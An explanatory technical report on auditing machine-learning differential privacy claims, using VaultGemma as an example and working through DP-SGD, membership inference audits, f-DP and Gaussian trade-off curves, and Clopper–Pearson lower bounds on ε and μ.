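# Auditing a model's differential privacy claim with membership inference attacks and trade-off curves

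## What does a developer promise with a differential privacy guarantee, and what can an audit test?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one record in the data behind it. Developers apply it to machine learning models, which can otherwise memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to users. A developer who trains a model this way usually publishes a number, ε (epsilon), for the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means the model can reveal less about any one record. In a privacy audit, other people test this number by attacking the model, or models from the same training procedure, and trying to tell which records the developer used. If they succeed more often than ε permits, the developer's number is wrong.

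### The definition

The standard compares two training sets that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record. These are neighbouring datasets. Training involves chance, because the software picks batches of data and adds noise at random, so each dataset can lead to many different models, some more likely than others. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

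Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The guarantee means that adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ (delta). In the worst case, an algorithm could satisfy the guarantee and still expose each record outright with probability δ, or about δn of the n records. Developers therefore aim for a δ far below 1/n.

At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain person's record was in the training set can be at most 73% sure after studying the model. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981 and the same attacker could become 99.97% sure, which is hardly a limit. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, nevertheless rate any ε up to 10 as "reasonable" and reserve "strong" for values up to 1. They concede that a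 guarantee near 10 may look dubious on paper, but argue that ε is an upper bound for the worst case and that the usual calculation assumes the attacker sees far more of the training than attackers normally do.

### How training produces the number

The usual private training method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, computes for them a gradient (the change to the model's weights that would most reduce its error) and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD alters this routine, which Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, set out roughly as follows:

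1. The software forms a batch by including each record independently with a small probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length. This clipping caps how far one record can push the model.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
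4. In most versions it divides the noisy sum by the batch size, and then updates the weights.

A privacy accountant is a program that turns these settings into a guarantee. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) lists its inputs as the sampling rate q, the number of steps and the noise. The accountant calculates how much one record can shift the distribution of the noisy sum in a single step, then combines all the steps. Adding up the ε of every step would give a valid but uselessly large total, so modern accountants track the privacy loss in more detail and convert it to (ε, δ) only at the end. The developer fixes δ and reads off ε. The guarantee also covers anything later computed from the noisy updates without going back to the data, including the final weights.

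Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025, illustrates the scale. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes 100,000 training steps with an expected batch of 517,989 text sequences and a noise multiplier of about 0.61. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a given sequence would enter only about four of the 100,000 batches. If an attacker knew which four, noise this light would not hide the sequence for long. Random sampling keeps the attacker from knowing, and the accountant's result of ε = 2.0 depends heavily on this sampling.

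The accountant does not inspect the data or the trained model. It proves a guarantee for the procedure its inputs describe, and that guarantee holds only if the code carries out the procedure. Wang and colleagues argue that the standard proof often covers the noisy sum but not the division that follows. If the divisor depends on the size of the dataset, it differs between neighbouring datasets and so leaks information about the extra record. In a model with many parameters these leaks add up, and the true guarantee can be weaker than the published one.

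### What a complete claim contains

A value of ε means little without four further facts. The table gives them for VaultGemma, from the technical report.

| Part of the claim | What it settles | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| ε | The factor by which one record can change a probability | At most 2.0 |
| δ | The extra allowance | At most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Protected unit | What counts as one record | A sequence of 1,024 tokens |
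| Definition of neighbouring | How the two datasets differ | A blank record takes the place of one sequence ("zeroing-out") |
| Released outputs | What the attacker may see | The final weights, open to download |

Comparing ε alone can mislead. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* compares two procedures with Gaussian noise, one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and the other with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The first has the smaller ε but is less private. Each such procedure satisfies a range of (ε, δ) pairs at once, so reporting a single pair discards most of the information available from the privacy accountant. A trade-off function keeps that information by bounding the attacker's errors along a whole curve. VaultGemma's δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, much larger than the rule of thumb recommends. This is less of a concern because, as Ponomareva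 and colleagues point out, Gaussian noise does not fail in the all-or-nothing way that the rule guards against.

The protected unit matters more to the people behind the data. Google's engineers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence doesn't correspond to one document or one person. In *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They add that user-level protection, which treats all of one person's data as the unit, would be better wherever a developer can match data to users.

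The guarantee weakens quickly when a document is repeated. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted the copies as separate units. Under the standard conversion given by Ponomareva and colleagues, k records together have a guarantee of only (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). For a short document that appears in seven sequences, ε is 14 and δ is about 0.0009, which raises the factor e^ε from about 7 to 1.2 million.

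Google prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training samples and found no memorised continuations. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested it on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger related model that Google trained without differential privacy. This result is consistent with ε = 2.0, because the guarantee protects each sequence separately, but it shows that a differentially private model can still repeat text from its training data.

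The meaning of ε also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Under "add-or-remove", one dataset has an extra record; under "zero-out", a blank takes that record's place; under "replace-one", any other record may take its place. Ponomareva and colleagues treat the first two as comparable and a replace-one guarantee as about twice as strong at the same ε. For example, if a procedure adds up numbers between −1 and 1, removing one changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. Zero-out also has the advantage of keeping both datasets the same size, so dividing by a fixed batch size doesn't reveal whether the record is present.

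Users of a model may not see the full terms of its privacy guarantee. Google's *vaultgemma-1b* model card gives ε and δ and refers to protection for "individual examples", but readers need the technical report for the exact unit of protection and the definition of neighbouring datasets.

A differential privacy claim also has a limited scope. VaultGemma's guarantee does not cover its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which is the ordinary non-private one that Google uses for other models. The guarantee covers only the original training data, not anything a customer adds later. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, a 2026 paper on adapting small language models for security response teams, reports that VaultGemma memorised test strings from a later round of training. This memorisation does not violate the guarantee.

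### A promise about the procedure

The probabilities in the definition range over all the models that the training procedure might have produced, so a single file of weights has no ε. In principle, a developer could arrive at the same weights with or without noise, and nobody could tell which by inspecting the file. Chance also affects whether a particular model reveals a record, so a model from a sound procedure might reveal one that a model from a careless procedure does not.

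An auditor therefore needs repeated trials. The direct way is to train many models, half with a certain record and half without, and measure how well an attack separates the two groups. Other designs use less compute by doing a single training run and choosing at random which of many test records to include.

### How an audit attacks the claim

A membership inference attack scores a record, for example by how well the model predicts its text, and guesses that the record was in the training set if the score passes a threshold. Two error rates measure the attack's performance. The false positive rate is the share of records outside the training set that the attack labels as members, and the false negative rate is the share of training records that it misses. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other, so neither rate is very informative alone.

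Ordinary records are poor tests of the guarantee, because a model often treats a typical sentence the same way whether or not it was in the training data. But the guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the auditor can plant a worst-case record, called a canary. It may be a string of random words, an image with the wrong label or, if the auditor can intervene in training, an artificial gradient unlike any real one.

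How much the auditor can see makes a large difference. This report distinguishes three levels of access:

- **White-box access**: the auditor sees every update during training. This is the attacker that the accountant assumes.
- **Hidden-state access**: the auditor sees only the final weights, and perhaps the starting weights.
- **Black-box access**: the auditor can only send queries to the finished model.

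Ponomareva and colleagues report that audits with white-box access have come close to the accountant's ε for Gaussian noise, while audits that use only the final model's predictions have fallen far short of it. Anyone who downloads VaultGemma can inspect its hidden states, but they can't tell from the download which sequences Google trained it on, and they can't plant a canary because training is already over.

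### Why the evidence runs one way

The accountant gives an upper bound on how much the training procedure can leak. If the proof and the code are right, no attack can do better than ε allows. An attack gives a lower bound, because the procedure must leak at least as much as the attack reveals. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) state the limit in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* by saying that the share of members an attack catches can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ.

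Suppose a developer claims ε = 2 with a negligible δ, and an attack wrongly flags 1% of the records that were not used in training. If the claim is true, the attack should flag no more than 7.4% of the records that were used. If it flags 20% of them, the true ε must be at least about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20%/1%) and the claim is false, provided that the auditor ran enough trials to rule out chance and tested the same privacy unit and procedure that the developer described. If it flags only 3%, the lower bound on ε is about 1.1. That result is as consistent with a true ε of 20 as with 2, since the attack may have been weak and a better one could later flag far more.

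### Why anyone audits a proven guarantee

A mathematical proof that an algorithm is differentially private does not guarantee that software implements it correctly. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affected the stated guarantees. The causes included wrong estimates of how far one record can shift a result.

Even if the code is correct, the stated privacy guarantee can be wrong if the developer gives the privacy accountant settings that do not match the run. This mistake is easy to make with sampling. Many training systems shuffle the data and work through it in fixed batches, while the accountant's formula may assume that each record is drawn into each batch independently. Sinha and McKenna recount that Google's team began with a simpler way of loading batches and had to rebuild that part of the system before training VaultGemma.

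Buyers and regulators also have to rely on the claim. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page lists "Helps ensure privacy compliance" among the model's benefits. The US standards institute NIST (2025) published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, partly because, without common standards, a software vendor may promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the data. A hospital that buys such software can read the proof, if the vendor supplies one, but the proof doesn't show whether the vendor's code follows it.

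## How does a privacy parameter become a limit on an attacker's errors?

An attacker who wants to know whether a developer used a certain record in training must decide which of two probability distributions produced an observation, a standard problem in statistics. The observation here is the trained model. Let D be the training set without the record, and D′ the same set with the record added. Adding the record changes the probability of each possible model. The attacker has to choose between the null hypothesis that the model came from D and the alternative that it came from D′.

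In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) specify that this attacker knows the training procedure, every record in D, and the record in question. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is whether the developer added that record. Few real attackers know this much, but a limit that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

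For a single record, the attacker's two error rates are probabilities over repeated training runs. The false positive rate α applies when the model was trained on D, and the false negative rate β applies when it was trained on D′.

### From the definition to two inequalities

Any attack that ends in a yes or a no amounts to a set S of models for which the answer is "member". So α is the probability that training on D gives a model in S, and 1 − β, the true positive rate, is the probability that training on D′ does. The definition then gives the familiar limit on the true positive rate:

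1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ.

The definition also applies to the models outside S, and with the two datasets in the opposite order:

1 − α ≤ e^ε · β + δ.

Solving both inequalities for β gives two lower limits on the false negative rate, 1 − δ − e^ε·α and e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α). The attacker's false negative rate can't be lower than the larger of the two.

*A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proved the first of these limits for δ = 0, showing that a test with false positive rate α has a true positive rate of at most e^ε·α. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) extended the result to any δ and proved the converse, that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets obeys both inequalities. The converse holds because every set S in the definition is a possible attack.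 Limiting the errors of every attack in this way is therefore equivalent to the privacy guarantee, so an auditor can test the guarantee by counting errors.

If ε = 4.38 and δ = 10⁻⁵, e^ε is about 80. At a false positive rate of 5%, the first limit is about 1 − 80 × 0.05 = −3, which rules out nothing. The second is about 0.95/80, or 1.2%. Under this guarantee, an attacker who accepts 5% false positives could recognise the record almost 99% of the time.

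### The best possible attack

The two inequalities hold for every procedure with the stated ε and δ, including the worst one. A particular procedure may leave the attacker much less room. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe that room with a trade-off function. For two distributions P and Q, it gives the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach without exceeding a given false positive rate:

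T(P, Q)(α) = the smallest β among all tests whose false positive rate is at most α.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, makes it possible to find this value without searching through every conceivable attack. By the lemma, the best test depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the alternative hypothesis divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. The test outputs "member" when this ratio is above some threshold.

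A small example shows why. Suppose that training can end in only three ways.

| Outcome | Probability without the record | Probability with the record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| B | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| C | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |

The attacker is allowed a false positive rate of at most 5%. Answering "member" only on outcome A reaches that limit and catches the record 20% of the time. Answering "member" only on one in five B outcomes also reaches the limit, but catches the record just 8% of the time. A is the better choice because it yields four true positives for each false positive, while B yields 1.6. If the limit is 10%, the best plan is to answer "member" on every A and one in five Bs, for a true positive rate of 28%.

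The same argument works for any number of outcomes. If a test includes an outcome with a low ratio and leaves out one with a higher ratio, the attacker can swap some of the first for some of the second and detect the record more often without changing the false positive rate. No such swap can improve a test that includes outcomes in order of their ratio, highest first. The attacker may have to decide at random for outcomes at the threshold to reach the allowed false positive rate exactly.

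In the example, the trade-off function starts at β = 100% for α = 0, falls to 80% at α = 5% and 40% at α = 30%, and reaches zero at α = 100%. Straight lines join these points, and the steepness of each line is the likelihood ratio of the outcome the attacker is adding. A trade-off function never rises, because allowing more false positives can't hurt the attacker. It never lies above the line β = 1 − α, because an attacker who ignores the model and says "member" at random with probability α reaches that line. It is also convex (it never bulges upward), because the attacker can choose between two attacks at random.

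A higher curve means better privacy. Dong and colleagues use this to define a guarantee that they call f-differential privacy, or f-DP. A procedure M is f-DP if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every α,

T(M(D), M(D′))(α) ≥ f(α).

The developer promises a whole curve f, and no attack on any record may fall below it.

### An angular curve and a smooth one

Ordinary differential privacy is a special case of f-DP. Putting the two limits on β together, and adding that an error rate can't be negative, gives the curve

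f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}.

On a graph with false positives along the bottom and false negatives up the side, the curve starts at 1 − δ, just below the top left corner, because the guarantee allows an attack to detect the record with probability δ without ever raising a false alarm. The curve drops steeply until the two error rates are equal, then bends sharply and runs almost flat towards the bottom right. With ε = 4.38, the bend comes where both rates are about 1.2%, so the curve stays close to both axes and rules out very few combinations of error rates.

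Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, uses a smooth curve instead. It compares the attack with the simpler task of telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. A procedure is μ-GDP if detecting any record is at least as hard as that simpler task.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the curve in a few steps. For a number x, the likelihood ratio of the two bell curves is e^(μx − μ²/2), which grows as x grows. The best test is therefore to answer "mean μ" whenever x exceeds some threshold t. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal draw is at most x. Then:

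1. The false positive rate is the chance that a draw with mean 0 exceeds t, so α = 1 − Φ(t).
2. The threshold for a chosen false positive rate is t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α).
3. The false negative rate is the chance that a draw with mean μ stays at or below t, which is Φ(t − μ).

Substituting the threshold into the last line gives

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

When μ = 1, which corresponds to the same ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the threshold for 5% false positives is 1.645. The attacker answers "member" only when the observation is at least 3.1 times as likely with the record as without it. The false negative rate is Φ(0.645), or 74%. At 5% false positives, no attack can detect the record more than about 26% of the time, while the (ε, δ) curve allows almost 99%.

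This curve bends smoothly below the diagonal of random guessing. It starts at the top left corner, so an attack with no false positives detects no members, and it ends at the bottom right. Each μ gives exact error rates. For μ = 1, the two rates are equal at 31%, compared with 1.2% on the angular curve. Increasing μ moves the curve towards the axes, and curves for different μ never cross between their endpoints, so a smaller μ always means more privacy. Dong and colleagues judge μ = 0.5 to be reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically not private, since an attacker could then hold both error rates at 7%.

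### Where the bell curves come from

The comparison with two normal distributions exactly describes the Gaussian mechanism, the central operation in DP-SGD. The mechanism computes a number from the data and adds normally distributed noise. How well the noise hides a record depends on the standard deviation of the noise and on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the number.

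Suppose that the number is a sum in which each record counts for at most 1, and that the noise has standard deviation 2. The released value follows a bell curve centred on the true sum. Adding a record moves the centre by at most 1 and leaves the width alone. An attacker who knows D can subtract the sum without the record and divide by 2. What remains is a draw from a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean 0 if the record is absent and at most 0.5 if it is present. So the mechanism is 0.5-GDP, and in general

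μ = sensitivity / standard deviation of the noise.

The result is tight because a record that moves the sum by the full sensitivity gives the attacker exactly the curve G_μ. A record that moves the sum less gives a higher curve, so an auditor who wants to come close to the limit needs a canary that uses the full sensitivity. Under the replace-one definition of neighbouring datasets, the sensitivity of a sum doubles, and so does μ for the same noise.

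The same reasoning applies to DP-SGD, where the sum is a gradient with millions or billions of entries. The noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, so the attacker learns something only along the direction in which the record would shift the sum. Clipping limits that shift to C, so a single step is (1/σ)-GDP if the record is certain to be in the batch.

### Converting μ into ε and δ

A developer who knows μ can work out δ for any chosen ε. By the first inequality, δ must be at least as large as the true positive rate minus e^ε times the false positive rate, for every attack. In the Gaussian case this difference is largest when the attacker sets the threshold at the point where the likelihood ratio equals e^ε, which is t = ε/μ + μ/2. Inserting that threshold gives the conversion formula

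δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε·Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 1 and ε = 4.38, the first term is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the second about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, so their difference, δ, is about 10⁻⁵. Dong and colleagues show that the conversion loses no information, because a procedure is μ-GDP if and only if it satisfies (ε, δ(ε))-differential privacy for every ε ≥ 0.

The procedure satisfies every one of these pairs. Each pair contributes a straight line and its mirror image, and the Gaussian curve is the upper edge of all these lines. A single pair touches the curve at only one point and its mirror image. For the pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵), the first of these points has a false positive rate of about one in two million and a true positive rate of about five in 100,000. At a false positive rate of 5%, the pair that touches the curve is roughly (1.14, 0.10), and it limits the attacker to a true positive rate of 26%. No developer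 would publish a δ of 0.10, because on its own it would permit a procedure that exposes one record in ten outright.

An auditor can't easily observe events as rare as one in two million. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard guarantee concerns outcomes with probability around δ, so an auditor may need a great many training runs to see even one. Knowing the shape of the trade-off curve lets the auditor work with common errors instead.

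The table gives the highest true positive rate that any attack can reach against a procedure with a Gaussian trade-off curve. The last column gives the limit implied by the (ε, δ) pair alone.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest true positive rate at 1% FPR | Highest true positive rate at 5% FPR | Same, from the (ε, δ) pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.9% | 8.2% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 3.4% | 12.6% | 37% |
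| 1 | 4.38 | 9.2% | 26.0% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 7.05 | 20.4% | 44.2% | over 99% |
| 2 | 10.00 | 37.2% | 63.9% | over 99% |
| 3 | 16.68 | 75.0% | 91.2% | over 99% |

The 1% column matches Gomez and colleagues' published values for μ up to 2, and the other entries follow from the formulas above. With Gaussian noise, ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 1.31, and ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ corresponds to μ = 1.26. A smaller μ means stronger privacy, so the second procedure is more private even though its ε is larger.

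The gap between the last two columns also appears in real training. Gomez and colleagues examine the training settings of an image classifier whose developers reported ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 10%, the exact trade-off curve limits an attack to a true positive rate of 61%, while the reported ε and δ alone would allow more than 99.9%. A Gaussian curve with μ = 1.57 matches the exact curve almost perfectly.

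A single (ε, δ) pair can't be converted back to μ in general. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any ε and any δ above zero, some procedure satisfies the pair but is not μ-GDP for any finite μ. Such a procedure might expose a record completely with probability δ, which no Gaussian curve permits. An auditor can therefore use a published (ε, δ) to look up μ in the table only if they also know that the procedure's curve is Gaussian, or close to it.

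### Adding up the steps of a training run

A training run releases many noisy sums, and the attacker may combine them all. Trade-off functions can track the combined effect exactly. Dong and colleagues prove that if each step satisfies its own trade-off curve, the whole run satisfies the curve for an attacker who sees one independent observation from each step. This holds even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as in training.

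For Gaussian curves the rule is short. Steps with parameters μ₁, μ₂, …, μₙ together satisfy μ-GDP with

μ² = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ².

The case of two steps shows why the squares add. The attacker sees two noisy numbers, one from each step, which together mark a point on a plane. Adding the record shifts the centre of the cloud of possible points by μ₁ along one axis and μ₂ along the other, so by Pythagoras the centre moves √(μ₁² + μ₂²). The noise is the same in every direction, so only this distance determines how well the attacker can tell whether the record was included.

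One hundred steps with μ = 0.1 each therefore give μ = 1, or ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Each of these steps also satisfies about (0.447, 10⁻⁷), but adding up those (ε, δ) pairs gives (44.7, 10⁻⁵), a guarantee too weak to be useful in practice. Kairouz and colleagues found the best total that one can prove from a single pair per step. It improves on the simple sum, but it takes several pairs to express, and it can't recover the information the developer discarded by reducing each step to one pair.

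The rule also shows how much random sampling matters. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of about 0.61 means μ = 1.64 for a step that is certain to include a given sequence. For an attacker who saw every update and knew which four batches contained the sequence, μ would be √4 × 1.64, or about 3.3. That attacker could keep both error rates near 5%, far below what the published ε of 2.0 allows. Sampling also changes the shape of each step's curve, so the combined curve is no longer exactly Gaussian.

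Several copies of one record weaken the privacy guarantee more than the same number of steps does. The copies all push the sum in the same direction, so their shifts add directly, and a μ-GDP procedure gives a group of k records only kμ-GDP. Seven copies multiply μ by seven, while seven equal steps multiply it by about 2.6.

### Why any attack score is admissible

Real attackers rarely compute the likelihood ratio of a whole model, because they would need to know how probable its exact weights were under each dataset. They use substitutes, such as the model's error on the record or the output of a second model trained to recognise members. An audit can use any of these because of post-processing, the property that anything computed from the output of an f-DP procedure is also f-DP.

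Processing the output can only raise the trade-off curve or leave it unchanged. An attacker with the original output could do the same processing and apply any test available on the result, with the same two error rates. The best test on the original output must therefore be at least as good as the best test on the processed output.

Training processes the noisy updates into final weights, and the model uses those weights to answer a user's queries. Computing an attack score and comparing it with a threshold are further processing steps. The attacker can lose information at each step but can't gain any. A crude score gives error rates well above the trade-off curve, which makes the audit weak. But if the training procedure satisfies its privacy claim, no score can have true error rates below the claimed curve.

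The result holds only if the processing depends on the data solely through the procedure's output, a condition that Kairouz and colleagues build into their version. The attacker may use public data, other models and full knowledge of D, since none of these reveals whether the developer added the record. The guarantee does not cover a score that uses a log of the batches or gradients from before the noise was added, so low error rates from such a score would not contradict the developer's claim.

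Suppose an auditor meets this condition and finds an attack with a true positive rate of 40% at a false positive rate of 5%, over enough trials to rule out luck. If the developer claimed μ = 1, the claim is false, because no attack on such a procedure can have a true positive rate above 26% at that false positive rate. The same result is compatible with a claim of only ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵ if the auditor knows nothing about the shape of the curve.

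## How are attack results turned into a lower bound on the privacy parameter?

An attack with a true positive rate of 40% at a false positive rate of 5% contradicts a claim of μ = 1, but only if these are its true rates. The true rates are averages over every model that the training procedure might produce, and an auditor can train only some of them. The auditor counts the attack's errors on those models and calculates how high the true error rates could plausibly be, given the counts. The lower bound is the smallest privacy parameter that permits error rates that high.

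### Training many models

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, brought this kind of audit to DP-SGD, using poisoned training data to make the presence of a record easier to detect. The approach is now called a multi-run audit. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, describe it in general form:

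1. The auditor fixes a dataset D and a canary x. The two neighbouring datasets are D and D with x added.
2. The auditor trains n models on D and another n on D with x, making fresh random choices each time.
3. The attack gives each model a score. A simple score is the model's error on x with the sign reversed, so that a high score points to a model that has seen the canary.
4. The auditor answers "member" for every model whose score reaches a threshold.
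5. The auditor counts the false positives among the first n models and the false negatives among the second n.
6. From each count, the auditor calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
7. The auditor converts the two upper bounds into a lower bound on μ or ε.

The auditor has to fix the threshold without looking at the scores that will be counted. One way is to train extra models, pick the threshold that works best on them, and then discard those models. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the formal procedure.

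The auditor uses the same dataset and canary throughout, so the result applies only to one pair of neighbouring datasets, but one pair is enough to refute a claim. The main drawback is the number of models to train. With n = 1,000, the auditor trains 2,000 models to test a single canary, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

### Allowing for luck

Auditors train each model independently and get one answer from it, right or wrong. The numbers of false positives and false negatives therefore each follow a binomial distribution. Auditors usually bound the two underlying error rates with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

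The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest true error rate that could still plausibly produce a count as low as the observed one. "Plausibly" has an exact meaning. If the auditor accepts a total error probability of γ, each of the two bounds gets half of it, and the upper bound is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have probability γ/2. For k errors in n runs,

upper bound = Beta⁻¹(1 − γ/2; k + 1, n − k),

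where Beta⁻¹ is the quantile function of the beta distribution, available in any statistics package.

Suppose an auditor tests a claim of μ = 1 with 1,000 runs of each kind and γ = 5%. The attack produces 50 false positives and 600 false negatives. The observed false positive rate is 5%, and the upper bound on the true rate is 6.54%. If the true rate were 6.54%, only one audit in 40 would show 50 or fewer false positives. The observed false negative rate is 60%, and the upper bound on the true rate is 63.1%.

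Each bound fails with a probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability that at least one of them fails is at most 5%. Any lower bound on the privacy parameter that follows from both therefore holds with 95% confidence. The lower bound varies from audit to audit, but if the auditor repeated the whole audit many times, it would be at or below the true parameter in at least 95% of the repetitions. A correct privacy guarantee would therefore be wrongly rejected in at most 5% of audits.

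The Clopper–Pearson method uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, so it provides at least the stated confidence at any sample size. The actual confidence is usually higher, which makes the resulting privacy bounds lower than necessary. The correction matters most for rare events. Modi and colleagues consider an attack with 11 true positives and a single false positive. The raw ratio of 11 to 1 gives an ε of about 2.4, but the corrected lower bound is zero, because such small counts are compatible with an attack that can't tell the two groups of models apart.

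### Solving for μ

If a procedure is μ-GDP, every attack on it satisfies β ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ). Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and rearranging gives

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β).

The right-hand side falls when either error rate rises. The auditor doesn't know the true rates but has an upper bound on each, and inserting both gives the smallest value that the right-hand side can take:

μ_lower = Φ⁻¹(1 − α_upper) − Φ⁻¹(β_upper).

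If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero. In the example, Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.0654) is 1.511 and Φ⁻¹(0.631) is 0.333, so μ_lower is about 1.18. This exceeds the developer's claimed value of 1, so the audit contradicts the claim with 95% confidence. If the claim were true, an attack with a false positive rate of 5% would miss the canary in at least about 740 of 1,000 runs, but this attack missed it in 600.

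The auditor can also express the result as an ε. Inserting μ = 1.18 into the conversion formula with δ = 10⁻⁵ gives an ε of about 5.3, compared with 4.38 for the claimed μ = 1. The value of ε at this δ depends on the true curve at false positive rates below one in a million, but the auditor measured the curve only near 5%, so the figure of 5.3 assumes that the curve is Gaussian throughout. Refuting μ = 1 does not require this assumption, because a single point below the claimed curve is enough, whatever shape the true curve has. Modi and colleagues call the conversion to ε "GDP extrapolation" and treat it as a heuristic when the true curve is not Gaussian.

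Without that assumption, the counts still rule out the pair (1.09, 0.11), which every procedure with μ = 1 satisfies. But to compare the audit with a published ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, a reader has to rely on the shape of the curve or use a weaker formula.

### Why the direct formula gives a lower figure

The weaker formula comes straight from the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

ε_lower = ln((1 − β_upper − δ) / α_upper).

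The auditor also calculates the bound with the two error rates exchanged and keeps the larger result. In the example, the true positive rate is at least 36.9% and the false positive rate is at most 6.54%, so their ratio is at least 5.65, and its logarithm is about 1.7. Exchanging the error rates gives only 0.4. A lower bound of 1.7 does not contradict a claim of 4.38, although the same counts refuted μ = 1.

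Both calculations are correct, but the direct formula applies to any procedure, including one with the angular trade-off curve, while the calculation through μ applies only to procedures with Gaussian curves. Among those, a procedure with ε = 1.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would make the canary much harder to detect than the attack results show it to be.

The next table shows the lower bounds that the two routes give with more or fewer runs, if the observed error rates remain at 5% and 60%. All bounds have 95% confidence, and δ is 10⁻⁵.

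| Runs of each kind | Upper bound on FPR | Upper bound on FNR | μ_lower | ε_lower, Gaussian curve | ε_lower, direct formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.3% | 69.7% | 0.70 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 63.1% | 1.18 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 61.0% | 1.32 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 60.0% | 1.39 | 6.4 | 2.1 |

With 100 runs of each kind, the audit could not have refuted the claim of μ = 1. More runs bring both routes closer to their limits, but the limit of the direct formula is only ln(40%/5%), or about 2.1. To raise that limit, the auditor would have to move the threshold.

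Nasr and colleagues illustrate the problem using a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Even with unlimited trials and the best possible attack at a false positive rate of 23%, the direct formula gives an ε of only 0.3, although the mechanism leaks as much as its guarantee allows. To reach ε = 1, the auditor would need a threshold so extreme that very few scores pass it.

The Gaussian route doesn't have this problem. If the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 without the canary and mean μ with it, then a threshold t gives Φ⁻¹(1 − α) = t and Φ⁻¹(β) = t − μ. Subtracting the second from the first gives μ for any t. This holds exactly only for the true error rates. In a finite sample, an extreme threshold leaves few errors to count, so the bound becomes loose. Nasr and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on 5,000 observations, and the Gaussian route gave roughly the same bound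 across the range. The bound from the direct formula varied widely. It was zero at the threshold that is in theory best for that formula, because too few observations lay beyond that point.

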